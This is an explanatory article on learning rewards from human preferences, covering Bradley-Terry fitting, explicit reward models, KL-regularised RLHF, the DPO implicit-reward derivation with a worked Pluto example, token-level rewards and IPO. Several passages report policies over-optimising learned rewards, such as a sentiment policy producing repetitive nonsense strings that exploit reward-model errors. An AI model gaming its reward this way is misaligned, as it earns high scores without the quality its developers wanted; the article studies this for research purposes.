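# Implicit reward models and explicit reward learning

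## Background: learning a reward from preferences

Reward learning is a way of training AI models on human judgments. Developers use people's choices between outputs to fit a numerical score, called the reward, and then train a model to produce outputs that score well. For language models, this step usually follows pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and it accounts for much of the difference between a pretrained model and a chatbot that follows instructions.

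The reward can take two forms. An explicit reward model is a second neural network, which takes in a prompt and a response and outputs a score. An implicit reward needs no second network: anyone can compute it from a fine-tuned model and the model it started from, and it measures how much likelier fine-tuning has made a given output. Researchers have argued since 2023 over when the implicit kind can replace the explicit kind. (The phrase "implicit reward modelling" also has an unrelated use: Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, mean by it the fitting of a reward model to clicks, copies and skips.)

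### Why learn a reward

Reinforcement learning (RL) adjusts a model by trial and error to earn a higher reward. It therefore needs a reward function, and for many tasks nobody knows how to write one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of training a robot to scramble an egg. A formula over the robot's sensor readings that is simple enough to write will often reward behaviour that nobody wanted. People can demonstrate some tasks instead, but they cannot easily demonstrate movements for a body with many joints and a shape unlike their own.

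People can often recognise the right behaviour even when they can't specify a reward for it. In "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (Christiano et al., 2017), people watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. The researchers fitted a reward function to these choices while an agent trained on it. A simulated robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. Reinforcement learning needs far more scores than people could supply by hand, and the fitted function supplies them with almost no further human effort.

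Text raises a similar difficulty, though demonstrations are plentiful. Ordinary fine-tuning on human-written examples raises the probability of those examples, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, objected that this method treats inventing a fact the same as picking the wrong synonym, and that it rewards imitating bad examples as well as good ones. They instead trained models to summarize Reddit posts using human comparisons between summaries. People preferred summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries. The models trained on feedback had some advantage because they wrote longer summaries. At 6.7 billion parameters, length explained about a third of the gap.

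### Policies and preference pairs

A *policy* is a model seen as a probability distribution over outputs given a prompt. We write π(y | x) for the probability that the policy π gives to output y given prompt x. A language model computes this by multiplying together the probability of each token in y given the prompt and the tokens before it. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) sets the problem up this way and applies reward learning to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The *reference policy*, π_ref, is a fixed model whose probabilities are compared with the policy's. It is usually the same model before preference training.

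A *preference pair* consists of one prompt, two responses and a label showing which response is better. The better response is usually written y_w, for winner, and the other y_l, for loser. In *Lecture 2* of a course on the subject, Nathan Lambert uses the prompt "Explain why the sky is blue in one sentence." One response names Rayleigh scattering and explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The other says the sky is blue because light interacts with "the atmosphere and stuff". A reader can quickly choose the better response without a scoring guide.

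Christiano and colleagues found that people gave more consistent comparisons than absolute scores. Ziegler and colleagues had similar trouble when they asked for marks out of ten, although a mark would seem to yield more information per answer. Two careful labellers used the scale differently, and their marks drifted as the model changed and they grew used to its new output. However, comparisons carry no direct information about how good either response is in absolute terms, because a pair of terrible responses produces a winner just as a pair of excellent ones does. This limitation comes up repeatedly in the dispute over implicit rewards.

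### The Bradley-Terry model

Turning choices into scores takes an assumption about how scores give rise to choices. The standard one is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which dates from 1952. Statisticians had used paired comparisons long before anyone applied them to chatbots; Bradley, in *Paired Comparisons*, names food technology, marketing research and sport as the most notable applications. The model gives each item a positive strength, and the probability that one item beats another is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If the strength of a response is e raised to its reward r(x, y), this becomes

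P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = e^r(x, y₁) / (e^r(x, y₁) + e^r(x, y₂)) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Elo ratings in chess work on the same principle: a difference in points translates into a chance of winning.

Suppose two responses have rewards of 2 and 1. Their strengths are e² ≈ 7.39 and e¹ ≈ 2.72, so the first should win with probability 7.39 / 10.11 ≈ 0.73. Rewards of 102 and 101 give the same probability, because it depends only on the difference between the rewards. A difference of zero gives 0.5, and three gives about 0.95.

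Preference data therefore cannot determine the overall level of the reward. Since both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, the level can also vary from prompt to prompt without changing the predictions. A response with a reward of 2 on one prompt is thus not necessarily better than a response with a reward of 1 on another. Developers set the overall level by convention. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero.

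Fitting the reward means choosing r so that the observed choices become as probable as possible, or equivalently minimising the loss

L(r) = −E[log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))]

where E is the average over the preference pairs in the data. If the labeller in the example picks the response with reward 2, the loss on that pair is −log 0.73 ≈ 0.31. If the labeller picks the other one, it is −log 0.27 ≈ 1.31. The gradient behaves in the same way. An expected choice pushes the two rewards apart with a force of 0.27, whereas a surprising one pushes them in the opposite direction with a force of 0.73. If 73 labellers in 100 choose the first response, the pushes balance at a difference of one. If all 100 choose it, they never balance, and the loss goes on falling as the difference grows without limit. Large datasets rarely show the same pair to many people, so in practice something other than disagreement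 has to keep the scores finite, such as stopping early.

Lambert describes the Bradley-Terry model as "a useful approximation, not a law of nature." It assigns one number to each response, so it cannot represent circular preferences, and it treats a real difference of taste between two people as noise. It also implies that labellers almost never err when one response is far better. Christiano and colleagues rejected this assumption and built in a 10% chance that the labeller had answered at random.

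### The explicit reward model

An *explicit reward model* computes r(x, y) for responses that no one has labelled. Developers usually build one from a language model by replacing its last layer, which converts the hidden state (the model's internal vector of activations) into probabilities for the next token, with a linear layer that outputs a single number. They use the number at the end of the response as the score for the whole response. Only the new layer starts from random values. The rest of the model starts with weights already trained on text, which is why some tens of thousands of comparisons can be enough to train the reward model.

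In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe how they trained the reward model for InstructGPT, a family of OpenAI models that set the pattern for later chatbots. Contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. When the team shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted within a single pass through the data, so they processed all the pairs from each prompt as a unit. The reward model had 6 billion parameters even when the policy had 175 billion, both to save computation and because training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable.

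In cross-validation, these reward models predicted 72% of the choices made by the labellers they had learned from, and 70% of those made by other labellers. The labellers agreed with each other only 73% of the time. If labellers are interchangeable, a model that always predicted the majority's choice would match an individual labeller between 73% and 84% of the time, depending on how the disagreement is spread over the pairs. The reward models were therefore closer to the best achievable accuracy than the raw figures suggest. The small drop on new labellers indicates that the models had learned more than the quirks of a few people.

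### Optimising the policy

*RLHF*, reinforcement learning from human feedback, here means the two-stage method: fit an explicit reward model to preferences, then optimise the policy against it by RL. The second stage maximises the *KL-regularised objective*,

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x))

in which the policy itself generates the responses y. The KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference. It is the average, over the policy's own responses, of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)). It equals zero when the two distributions coincide, and it grows as the policy concentrates on responses that the reference would seldom produce. The coefficient β sets the price of that movement.

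In effect, each response's score is its reward minus β times its log-ratio. Ziegler and colleagues set β to 0.1 for summaries of news articles, so a summary that is twenty times likelier under the policy than under the reference (log 20 ≈ 3) loses about 0.3 points of reward. If β is large, the policy barely changes. Lambert points out in *Lecture 6* that a policy trained with a small β can over-optimise, meaning that its trained reward keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. On some tasks, Ziegler and colleagues instead adjusted β during training to hold the divergence at a chosen value.

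The penalty is needed mainly because a reward model is accurate only near the responses it was trained on. RL searches for responses with high scores, and some responses score high only because the reward model is wrong about them. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy for positive sentiment without any penalty, it produced strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The penalty also discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

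A bug in the same project showed that the KL term can keep a policy close to ordinary language, but that the quality of its output depends on the reward. The bug reversed the reward but left the pull towards natural language in place. Labellers had been told to give low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write fluent but sexually explicit text every time, even when the prompt was innocent.

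In each round of training, the policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores each finished response, and an RL algorithm updates the policy. Early work used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far a single update can move the policy. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), implementations usually apply the score at the last token and spread the KL penalty over all tokens. Ouyang and colleagues found that labellers preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to that of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. This result established the value of human feedback, from both demonstrations and comparisons, but did not isolate the separate reward model's contribution.

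### Offline and online training

*Offline training* uses a fixed set of responses, and *online training* uses responses sampled from the policy as it learns. RLHF combines the two. The reward model typically learns offline from labelled pairs, and the policy then learns online from its own new responses, which no person has seen. An explicit reward model makes this possible because it can score a new response immediately.

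It also creates a risk, because the policy's responses drift away from the ones people labelled. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the labels at the start of training, the agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and repeated the same rally over and over. The obvious remedy is to collect new labels as the policy changes, and Ziegler and colleagues also used the word "online" for this. In their experiments, it helped with summaries, where labellers preferred the resulting policy about 65% of the time, but made no difference to simple changes of style. They warned that results varied a good deal between training runs, and they recommended collecting labels in large batches because continuous labelling was so awkward to manage.

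A typical PPO setup takes a lot of memory and compute because it holds the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and a network that estimates future reward, and has to generate text throughout training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed a method, DPO, that avoids most of this. If a policy maximises the KL-regularised objective, its reward can be recovered, up to a constant for each prompt, from the log-ratio of the policy's probabilities to the reference policy's. DPO fits this implicit reward directly to the preference pairs, and so trains the policy in a single offline stage. This raises the question of whether a separate reward model is worth training.

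## How a policy defines a reward

The identity that lets DPO recover a reward from a policy is older than large language models. It takes only a little algebra to derive, but interpreting the result takes more care because many rewards lead to the same policy and training rarely reaches the exact optimum in practice.

### The optimum of the KL-regularised objective

Fix a prompt x. The expected reward and the KL term are both averages over the policy's own responses, so they fit under one average:

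J(π) = E[r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))]

The task is to choose probabilities π(y | x), summing to one, that make J as large as possible. Suppose that the policy can take any probabilities at all, which is true of a lookup table and roughly true of a large network. Writing r as β log exp(r/β), where exp(z) means e^z, moves the reward inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β E[log(π(y | x) / (π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)))]

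The denominator takes the reference's probability for each response and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward. These products do not sum to one, so they are not yet a probability distribution. Their sum over all possible responses is the *partition function*,

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

and dividing by it gives a proper distribution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

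In terms of π*, the objective becomes

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π(· | x) ‖ π*(· | x))

The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so J reaches its maximum only at π = π*. Rafailov and colleagues prove this in an appendix to the DPO paper and credit the result to earlier work; Lambert works through it line by line in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*. The last formula also shows that the maximum on prompt x is β log Z(x), and that any other policy falls short of it by β times its divergence from π*.

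In this example, the prompt is "Is Pluto a planet?" and only three responses are possible. The reference policy assigns probability 0.8 to "Yes", which is wrong. Only "No, a dwarf planet" receives a reward, and β is 1.

| | "Yes" | "No, a dwarf planet" | "No, a star" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Reference probability × exp(reward) | 0.8 | 0.272 | 0.1 |
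| Optimal probability | 0.683 | 0.232 | 0.085 |
| Implicit reward | −0.159 | 0.841 | −0.159 |
| Same, with a uniform reference | 0.717 | −0.363 | −1.363 |

The products in the third row sum to Z = 1.172, and dividing them by Z gives the optimal policy. The correct answer's probability more than doubles, but "Yes" is still the most likely response. More training would not change this, because the policy is already optimal. It has an expected reward of 0.232 and a KL penalty of 0.073, for a total of 0.159, which is log Z. The unchanged reference would score 0.1. A policy that always gave the correct answer would have the full reward of 1 but a penalty of log 10 ≈ 2.30. The correct answer would become the most likely response at this β only if its reward exceeded log 8 ≈ 2.08.

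### Solving for the reward

Taking logarithms of the formula for π* and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The first term on the right is the implicit reward, and the second is the per-prompt constant. In the Pluto example, adding the constant 0.159 to each entry in the "Implicit reward" row gives the original rewards of 0, 1 and 0.

For a language model, the probabilities in the first term can be computed exactly by running the policy and the reference once each over the response. (For diffusion models, researchers have to approximate them.) The constant is much harder to compute. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and responses 100 tokens long, Z(x) is a sum of about 10^470 terms. Rafailov and colleagues note that even estimating Z(x) takes a lot of computation, which makes it hard to use the closed form directly to build the optimal policy.

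Preference pairs make the constant unnecessary. It is the same for both responses in a pair, so it drops out of the difference in reward that the Bradley-Terry model uses:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(β log(π*(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x)) − β log(π*(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x)))

The implicit rewards of "No, a dwarf planet" and "Yes" differ by 0.841 + 0.159 = 1, so people should choose the correct answer 73% of the time, the same rate as under the original rewards. The constant also cancels when people rank several responses to one prompt. Replacing π* with a trainable policy and fitting this formula to human choices gives the DPO loss.

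### What stays undetermined

Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards equivalent if the difference between them depends only on the prompt. Equivalent rewards predict the same preferences and have the same optimal policy. They prove that every class of equivalent rewards contains exactly one reward of the form β log(π/π_ref), if β is positive and the reference policy gives every response a non-zero probability. A reward written as a log-ratio can therefore express any preferences that a Bradley-Terry reward can. This form only selects the member of each class for which Z(x) = 1.

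The selection discards the reward's overall level on each prompt, which preference pairs could not determine anyway. An implicit reward is the true reward minus β log Z(x), the best value attainable on prompt x, so it measures only how a response compares with other responses to the same prompt. This is enough to pick the best of ten answers to a question, but not to decide whether that answer is fit to show to a user or which of two questions the model answers worse.

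An explicit reward model trained on the same pairs provides no better information about this. The level of its scores for each prompt depends on how the network happens to generalise and on how its developers centred the scores.

An implicit reward of zero means that training left a response's probability unchanged, whatever the response's quality. Averaged over the reference's own responses, the implicit reward equals −β KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is negative whenever the policy differs from the reference. In the Pluto example the average is −0.059. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) uses this to explain why the implicit rewards of both the chosen and the rejected responses often fall during DPO training while the gap between them widens. Developers often prepare the reference by fine-tuning it on the chosen responses. Those responses then resemble samples from the reference,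 so their average implicit reward has to drop below zero. When the researchers skipped this fine-tuning, the implicit reward of the chosen responses stayed above zero. The argument is about an average, so it doesn't determine how far the probability of any particular good answer should fall.

When β is unknown, the policy also doesn't determine the scale of the reward. For the Pluto prompt with the same rewards but β = 0.25, the optimal policy is about (0.126, 0.859, 0.016), which makes the correct answer by far the most likely. A reward of 4 with β = 1 gives exactly the same policy. Someone who has only the probabilities from the reference and optimal policies can compute r/β up to a constant, but cannot separate r from β.

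Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) faced this difficulty in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, where they took a reward signal from a model's checkpoints before and after RL. Such a pair isn't enough to recover the original reward's scale or β. The unknown scale doesn't change how responses to the same prompt are ranked, since multiplying every reward by the same positive number preserves their order. It does matter when a developer has to weigh the signal against something else, such as a KL penalty on a new model. No fixed penalty chosen in advance suited every pair, so Feng and colleagues adjusted it during training.

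### The role of the reference

The last row of the table shows the result of judging responses without the reference, by the policy's probabilities alone, which amounts to using a uniform reference. The ranking is wrong, because "Yes" scores 1.08 higher than the correct answer. "Yes" also scores 2.08 higher than "No, a star", although both of these responses have a reward of zero.

Using another distribution π′ instead of π_ref adds an error of β log(π_ref(y | x) / π′(y | x)) to the implicit reward. If π′ is uniform, this error is a bonus for responses that were already likely under the model before training. In ordinary text, the bonus favors common phrasings and short answers, since every extra token lowers the probability of the whole response. Dividing by π_ref(y | x) removes the bonus and leaves only the change that training made.

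The right reference is the distribution that the training objective penalised the policy for moving away from, so a uniform reference is correct when training used one. Some RL methods add an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many responses. Up to a constant, this is the same as a KL penalty towards the uniform distribution. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) uses this simpler setting for much of its theory. There, the reward of a response is the sum of its token log-probabilities, and each policy corresponds to exactly one reward of this kind.

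### When the log-ratio is the training reward

If a policy π and a reference policy π_ref give non-zero probability to the same responses, their log-ratio defines a reward for which π is optimal. This is true by construction, because setting r = β log(π/π_ref) makes Z(x) = 1, and the closed form then returns π. It would be just as true if developers had produced π by adding random noise to a model's weights. So the fact that a policy is optimal for some reward is no evidence about what anyone trained it to do.

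The stronger claim is that the log-ratio recovers the reward developers used in training. This holds, up to the per-prompt constant, if the policy is the KL-regularised optimum for that reward, with that reference and β. Training only approximates this optimum, because developers stop RL runs after a limited number of updates and a network cannot change the probability of one response without changing others. Some developers also omit the KL penalty. The optimum would then put all its probability on the highest-scoring response, and the log-ratios of a policy still moving towards it would depend on when training stopped.

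Suppose training on the Pluto prompt at β = 1 ends early, at probabilities of (0.75, 0.15, 0.10). The implicit rewards are then −0.065, 0.405 and 0. The correct answer still ranks first, but it leads "Yes" by only 0.47 instead of 1. "No, a star" also ranks above "Yes", although the two should have equal rewards. An implicit reward reflects every change training made to the probabilities, including unintended and incomplete ones.

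Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation*, offer indirect evidence on how much this matters. They used the log-ratio from each of nine pairs of models as a reward for training another model, Qwen3-8B. When the models in a pair differed by RL or supervised fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B's average benchmark score rose by between 9.8 and 32.2 points. Four pairs differed only in size, and these helped much less, even though the larger model was better. That fits the theory, since nobody produced the larger model by starting from the smaller one and optimising a reward.

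However, one result fits this account less neatly, because a 4-billion-parameter model trained by RL still produced a gain of 25.9 points when Wu and colleagues compared it with a 1.7-billion-parameter model instead of its own starting point. Supervised fine-tuning is also not designed to maximise a reward. A log-ratio can evidently be a useful training signal without accurately matching any reward that a developer wrote down.

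With DPO there is no earlier reward to recover. The quality of the resulting reward depends on how well it fits the training data and generalises, as it does for an explicit reward model.

### Splitting the reward over tokens

A language model's probability for a response is a product of token probabilities, so the implicit reward is a sum:

β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) = Σ_t β log(π(y_t | s_t) / π_ref(y_t | s_t))

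Here y_t is the token at position t, and s_t is the prompt and all the tokens before that position. The equation is plain arithmetic and holds for any pair of policies. *From r to Q* departs from the natural reading of each term as the reward for one token.

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues treat writing as a series of decisions. The state s is the text so far, the action a is the next token, and the new state s′ is s with a added to the end. A reward r(s, a) may arrive at any token, although in RLHF it usually arrives only at the last. Let V*(s) be the highest value of the KL-regularised objective that is attainable from s onwards, with V* = 0 once the response has ended. The value of choosing a and then continuing optimally is

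Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + β log π_ref(a | s) + V*(s′)

The same argument as before, applied to a single token, gives the optimal policy:

π*(a | s) = exp((Q*(s, a) − V*(s))/β), where V*(s) = β log Σ_a exp(Q*(s, a)/β)

Q* is called a *soft* Q-function because V* is a smoothed version of the maximum over actions, whereas ordinary Q-learning uses the exact maximum. The formula for π* is also the softmax, the function that turns a language model's raw outputs, or logits, into probabilities. This is why the paper describes a language model as a Q-function in disguise. Any model's logits are the optimal soft Q-values for some reward, though that reward may be erratic. This restates the weaker of the two claims above in terms of tokens.

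Taking logarithms and subtracting β log π_ref(a | s) gives the value of a single term in the sum:

β log(π*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)) = r(s, a) + V*(s′) − V*(s)

RL researchers call the right-hand side an *advantage*. It is the immediate reward plus the change in prospects that the token brings about.

A token can have a high score inside a bad answer, as the Pluto example shows when "Yes", "No", "a dwarf planet" and "a star" are each treated as a single token. The reference gives "No" a probability of 0.2 and then gives each of the two continuations a probability of 0.5. Only "a dwarf planet" earns the reward of 1. The attainable value is 0.16 at the prompt and rises to 0.62 after "No". So "No" scores 0.46 although it earns no reward, because the correct answer is more likely after it. "A dwarf planet" then scores 1 − 0.62 = 0.38, and the two scores add up to the earlier 0.84. "A star" scores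 −0.62, which brings the total for "No, a star" to −0.16, the same as for "Yes".

### Reward shaping and token-level ambiguity

The extra terms V*(s′) − V*(s) have a form known from reward shaping, the practice of adding small rewards along the way to speed up learning. Some of these additions change the agent's final behaviour. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proved that adding Φ(s′) − Φ(s), for any function Φ of the state, leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number, this is the only kind of change guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy without further assumptions about the environment. (Under a KL penalty, even multiplication can change the optimal policy unless β grows by the same factor.) Φ is called a potential, by analogy with physics, because an agent's total gain in potential depends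 only on where its journey starts and ends.

The token-level log-ratio is the original reward after shaping with V* as the potential. When the log-ratios are summed over a whole response, the intermediate values of V* cancel and the final value is zero, leaving the total reward minus V*(x). Since V*(x) is β log Z(x), the per-prompt constant is the part of the shaping that does not cancel.

The reward is therefore much more ambiguous for tokens than for whole responses, because one number is missing for every possible prefix instead of one for every prompt. A reward that arrives entirely at the last token and a reward spread along the text can have the same optimal policy and predict the same choices between finished responses, so those choices cannot show which one people had in mind. The logits have a corresponding ambiguity, since adding the same number to every logit at one prefix changes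 the Q-values and the reward but not the probabilities. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) works out the full set of changes to a reward that preserve optimal policies, and gives a general account of earlier findings that data from several tasks can reduce the ambiguity.

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues checked whether token scores are informative in practice. They used DPO to train a 2.8-billion-parameter model on comparisons between whole summaries of Reddit posts, with no labels on individual words. One post was about a job offer of 38 thousand for an entry-level position. The researchers changed a correct summary of it to say the offer was 250 thousand for a management position. The token scores changed mainly at the altered words and little elsewhere, even in the text after the first error. However, the researchers inspected only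 a few examples by eye, and they called for a larger study.

They also argued that beam search, which extends several partial responses in parallel and keeps the most likely ones, should act as a search for reward. This is because the most likely response under the optimal policy is the one that maximises reward plus β log π_ref. With five beams, the DPO model's win rate against human-preferred summaries, as judged by GPT-4, rose by 10–15%. Wider searches produced much longer summaries and did worse.

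The π_ref term in that equivalence is easy to overlook, but it can change which response ranks first. On the Pluto prompt, the most likely response is "Yes", while the response with the highest implicit reward is "No, a dwarf planet".

### Origins in inverse reinforcement learning

The idea of recovering a reward from a policy comes from *inverse reinforcement learning*, which *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) defines as inferring a reward function that explains an expert's demonstrations. Ambiguity was a problem in this field from the start. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes all behaviour optimal, so it trivially explains any demonstration.

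*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) dealt with part of the problem by assuming a particular kind of imperfect expert. In the simplest case, where each action has only one possible outcome, the expert chooses a course of action with probability proportional to e raised to its total reward. This is the formula for π* with β = 1 and a uniform reference. A reward of zero then no longer explains all behavior, because it implies that the expert acts at random. According to Gleave and Toyer, a descendant of this method had become the most popular form of inverse RL by 2022.

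These methods were awkward to run. An outer loop proposed a reward, and an inner loop searched for the best policy under it. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, removed the nesting by learning a single soft Q-function. The softmax of Q gives the policy, and the Bellman equation, run backwards, gives the reward:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[V(s′)]

Here γ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. For a fixed policy, each Q-function corresponds to exactly one reward, so one network can represent both. Behaviour alone does not determine the reward, because a policy fixes its soft Q-values only up to an additive constant in each state. IQ-Learn adds a penalty on the reward that singles out one solution. On standard benchmarks, the rewards it learned from demonstrations correlated strongly with the true rewards.

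Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, applied the same technique to preferences, using simulated robots and people's choices between short segments of behaviour. They wrote the reward in terms of Q, put it into the Bradley-Terry model and trained Q directly, with no reward network. On six of eight tasks, the method roughly matched or beat their own implementation of the usual approach with an explicit reward, and its results varied less between runs.

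Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the predicted choices, but it raises the Q-values, which can then grow without limit during training. Hejna and Sadigh prevented this with a penalty on the size of the implicit reward. Without the penalty, the score fell from 73.6 to 10.4 on a simulated hopping task and from 57.6 to 13.8 on a task of moving a can. The log-ratio form needs no such penalty to fix the reward's level, because the probabilities of all responses must sum to one.

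In an appendix, Hejna and Sadigh show that when each prompt calls for a single decision, their method reduces to DPO, which another group was developing at the same time. Hejna then worked with the DPO researchers on *From r to Q*, which extends the correspondence to tokens. The earlier proofs required a discount factor below 1. The proof for language doesn't, because responses end and adding a token to a text has only one possible outcome. Since there is only one possible next state, the token formula can use V*(s′) directly. A robot's next state is partly random, so the formula would need an average over the possible next states.

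## The view that language models need no separate reward model

In RLHF, the reward model is only a means to a good policy. Rafailov and colleagues argue that developers can train such a policy without one. An implicit reward can represent any preferences that a Bradley-Terry reward can, so fitting a policy to the preferences also fits a reward. The fitted policy is already optimal for that reward, so RL is unnecessary.

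Proponents of this view also argue that skipping RL removes a source of instability. If every response to one prompt scores around 5 and every response to another scores around −5, this difference in level adds noise to the RL updates but doesn't help identify the better response to either prompt. PPO setups train another network to estimate the level so it can be subtracted, and that network can be hard to train. DPO doesn't need it, because both responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt and the level cancels when they are compared.

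### The DPO loss and its gradient

Substituting the implicit reward for r in the Bradley-Terry loss gives

L_DPO(π) = −E[log σ(β log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)))]

The training loss is an ordinary classification loss on pairs of responses. Computing it for each pair requires four numbers, the log-probabilities of the two responses under the policy and under the reference model. The policy generates no text during training.

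Write r̂(x, y) for the implicit reward under the current policy. The gradient of the loss is

∇L_DPO = −β E[σ(r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w)) (∇log π(y_w | x) − ∇log π(y_l | x))]

Training moves against the gradient, so each step raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The sigmoid in front scales the step by the probability, under the current implicit reward, that the rejected response would be preferred.

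Suppose a labeller preferred "No, a dwarf planet" to "Yes" on the Pluto prompt, and β = 1. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference, so both implicit rewards are zero and the weight is σ(0) = 0.5. Partway through, the policy gives the correct answer a probability of 0.15 and "Yes" a probability of 0.75, and the implicit rewards are 0.405 and −0.065. The weight has fallen to σ(−0.47) ≈ 0.38 even though "Yes" is still five times as likely as the correct answer, because the weight depends on how far the policy has moved from the reference, regardless of which answer is more likely.

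With a weaker KL penalty of β = 0.1, the same probabilities would give a reward difference of only 0.047 and a weight of 0.49, so DPO would still weight this pair almost as heavily as at the start of training. For the implicit rewards to differ by 1, the odds of the correct answer against "Yes" would have to grow by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000.

The reference model affects only the weight on each example's gradient, not its direction. When Rafailov and colleagues removed the weight, the model could degenerate into producing meaningless text. Because the weight depends only on the difference between the two responses' rewards, it doesn't prevent both responses from becoming less likely, a problem called likelihood displacement.

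### The original experiments

In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, using models of up to 6 billion parameters. In the most controlled test, GPT-2-large continued the openings of IMDb film reviews, and a sentiment classifier, which stood in for the true reward, picked the more positive of two continuations. Because the researchers knew the true reward, they could plot it against the KL divergence from the reference model over 22 training runs. DPO earned the highest reward at every level of divergence. It beat even a version of PPO that trained directly on the classifier's scores, so errors in a learned reward model cannot explain the whole gap between DPO and PPO.

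The DPO experiment on summarizing Reddit posts trained the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J on human comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. Both methods used a sampling temperature of 0, which makes a model always pick the most likely next token. Higher temperatures make the choice more random. PPO was more sensitive to temperature, and at high temperatures it could do no better than the base model.

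People who directly compared summaries from DPO and PPO chose DPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4, judging the same comparison, chose DPO's 54% of the time when its prompt asked for a concise summary and 47% of the time when the prompt did not mention concision. On news articles, which neither policy had trained on, DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries 36% of the time, and PPO's did so 26% of the time.

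The third task was dialogue, with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and a dataset of 170,000 conversations released by Anthropic. GPT-4 rated DPO's replies above the ones that labellers had chosen in the dataset. DPO also did at least as well as a method that takes much more compute, which generates 128 replies and keeps the one that an explicit reward model scores highest. The dialogue results don't allow a useful comparison with PPO, because the only PPO model tested did no better than the base Pythia model.

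The experiments showed that a far simpler method could compete with the PPO implementations of the time, but they were weaker evidence about what well-tuned RL could achieve. Rafailov and colleagues noticed a slight decline in performance late in dialogue training and asked whether it was a form of over-optimisation.

### IPO: a bounded target

DPO inherits a problem from the Bradley-Terry loss. When the labels for a pair are unanimous, the loss keeps falling as the losing response's probability approaches zero, whatever the value of β. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that small samples make uncertain preferences look certain. If 80% of people prefer one response, three random labellers will all agree 52% of the time, and a pair with only one label is always unanimous.

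They argue that RLHF suffers less from this because its reward model underfits, which keeps the scores finite, so the KL penalty still has an effect in the second stage. DPO loses this protection by leaving out the reward model. They concede this advantage to the two-stage method even though they also wanted to avoid a separate reward model.

Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), maximises the probability that the policy's response beats one drawn from the distribution that produced the data, minus β times the KL divergence from the reference. A probability cannot exceed 1, so no preference can be strong enough to overwhelm the penalty. The resulting loss is

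L_IPO(π) = E[(log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)) − 1/(2β))²]

Multiplying IPO's target by β gives a gap of exactly ½ between the two implicit rewards. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) notes that this target is the same for every pair, so IPO pushes harder on pairs where the preference is slight and holds back on pairs where it is clear. Suppose only two responses are possible, the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and everyone prefers the first. IPO gives the first response a probability of 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.51 at β = 10, while DPO drives that probability to 1 at both values of β.

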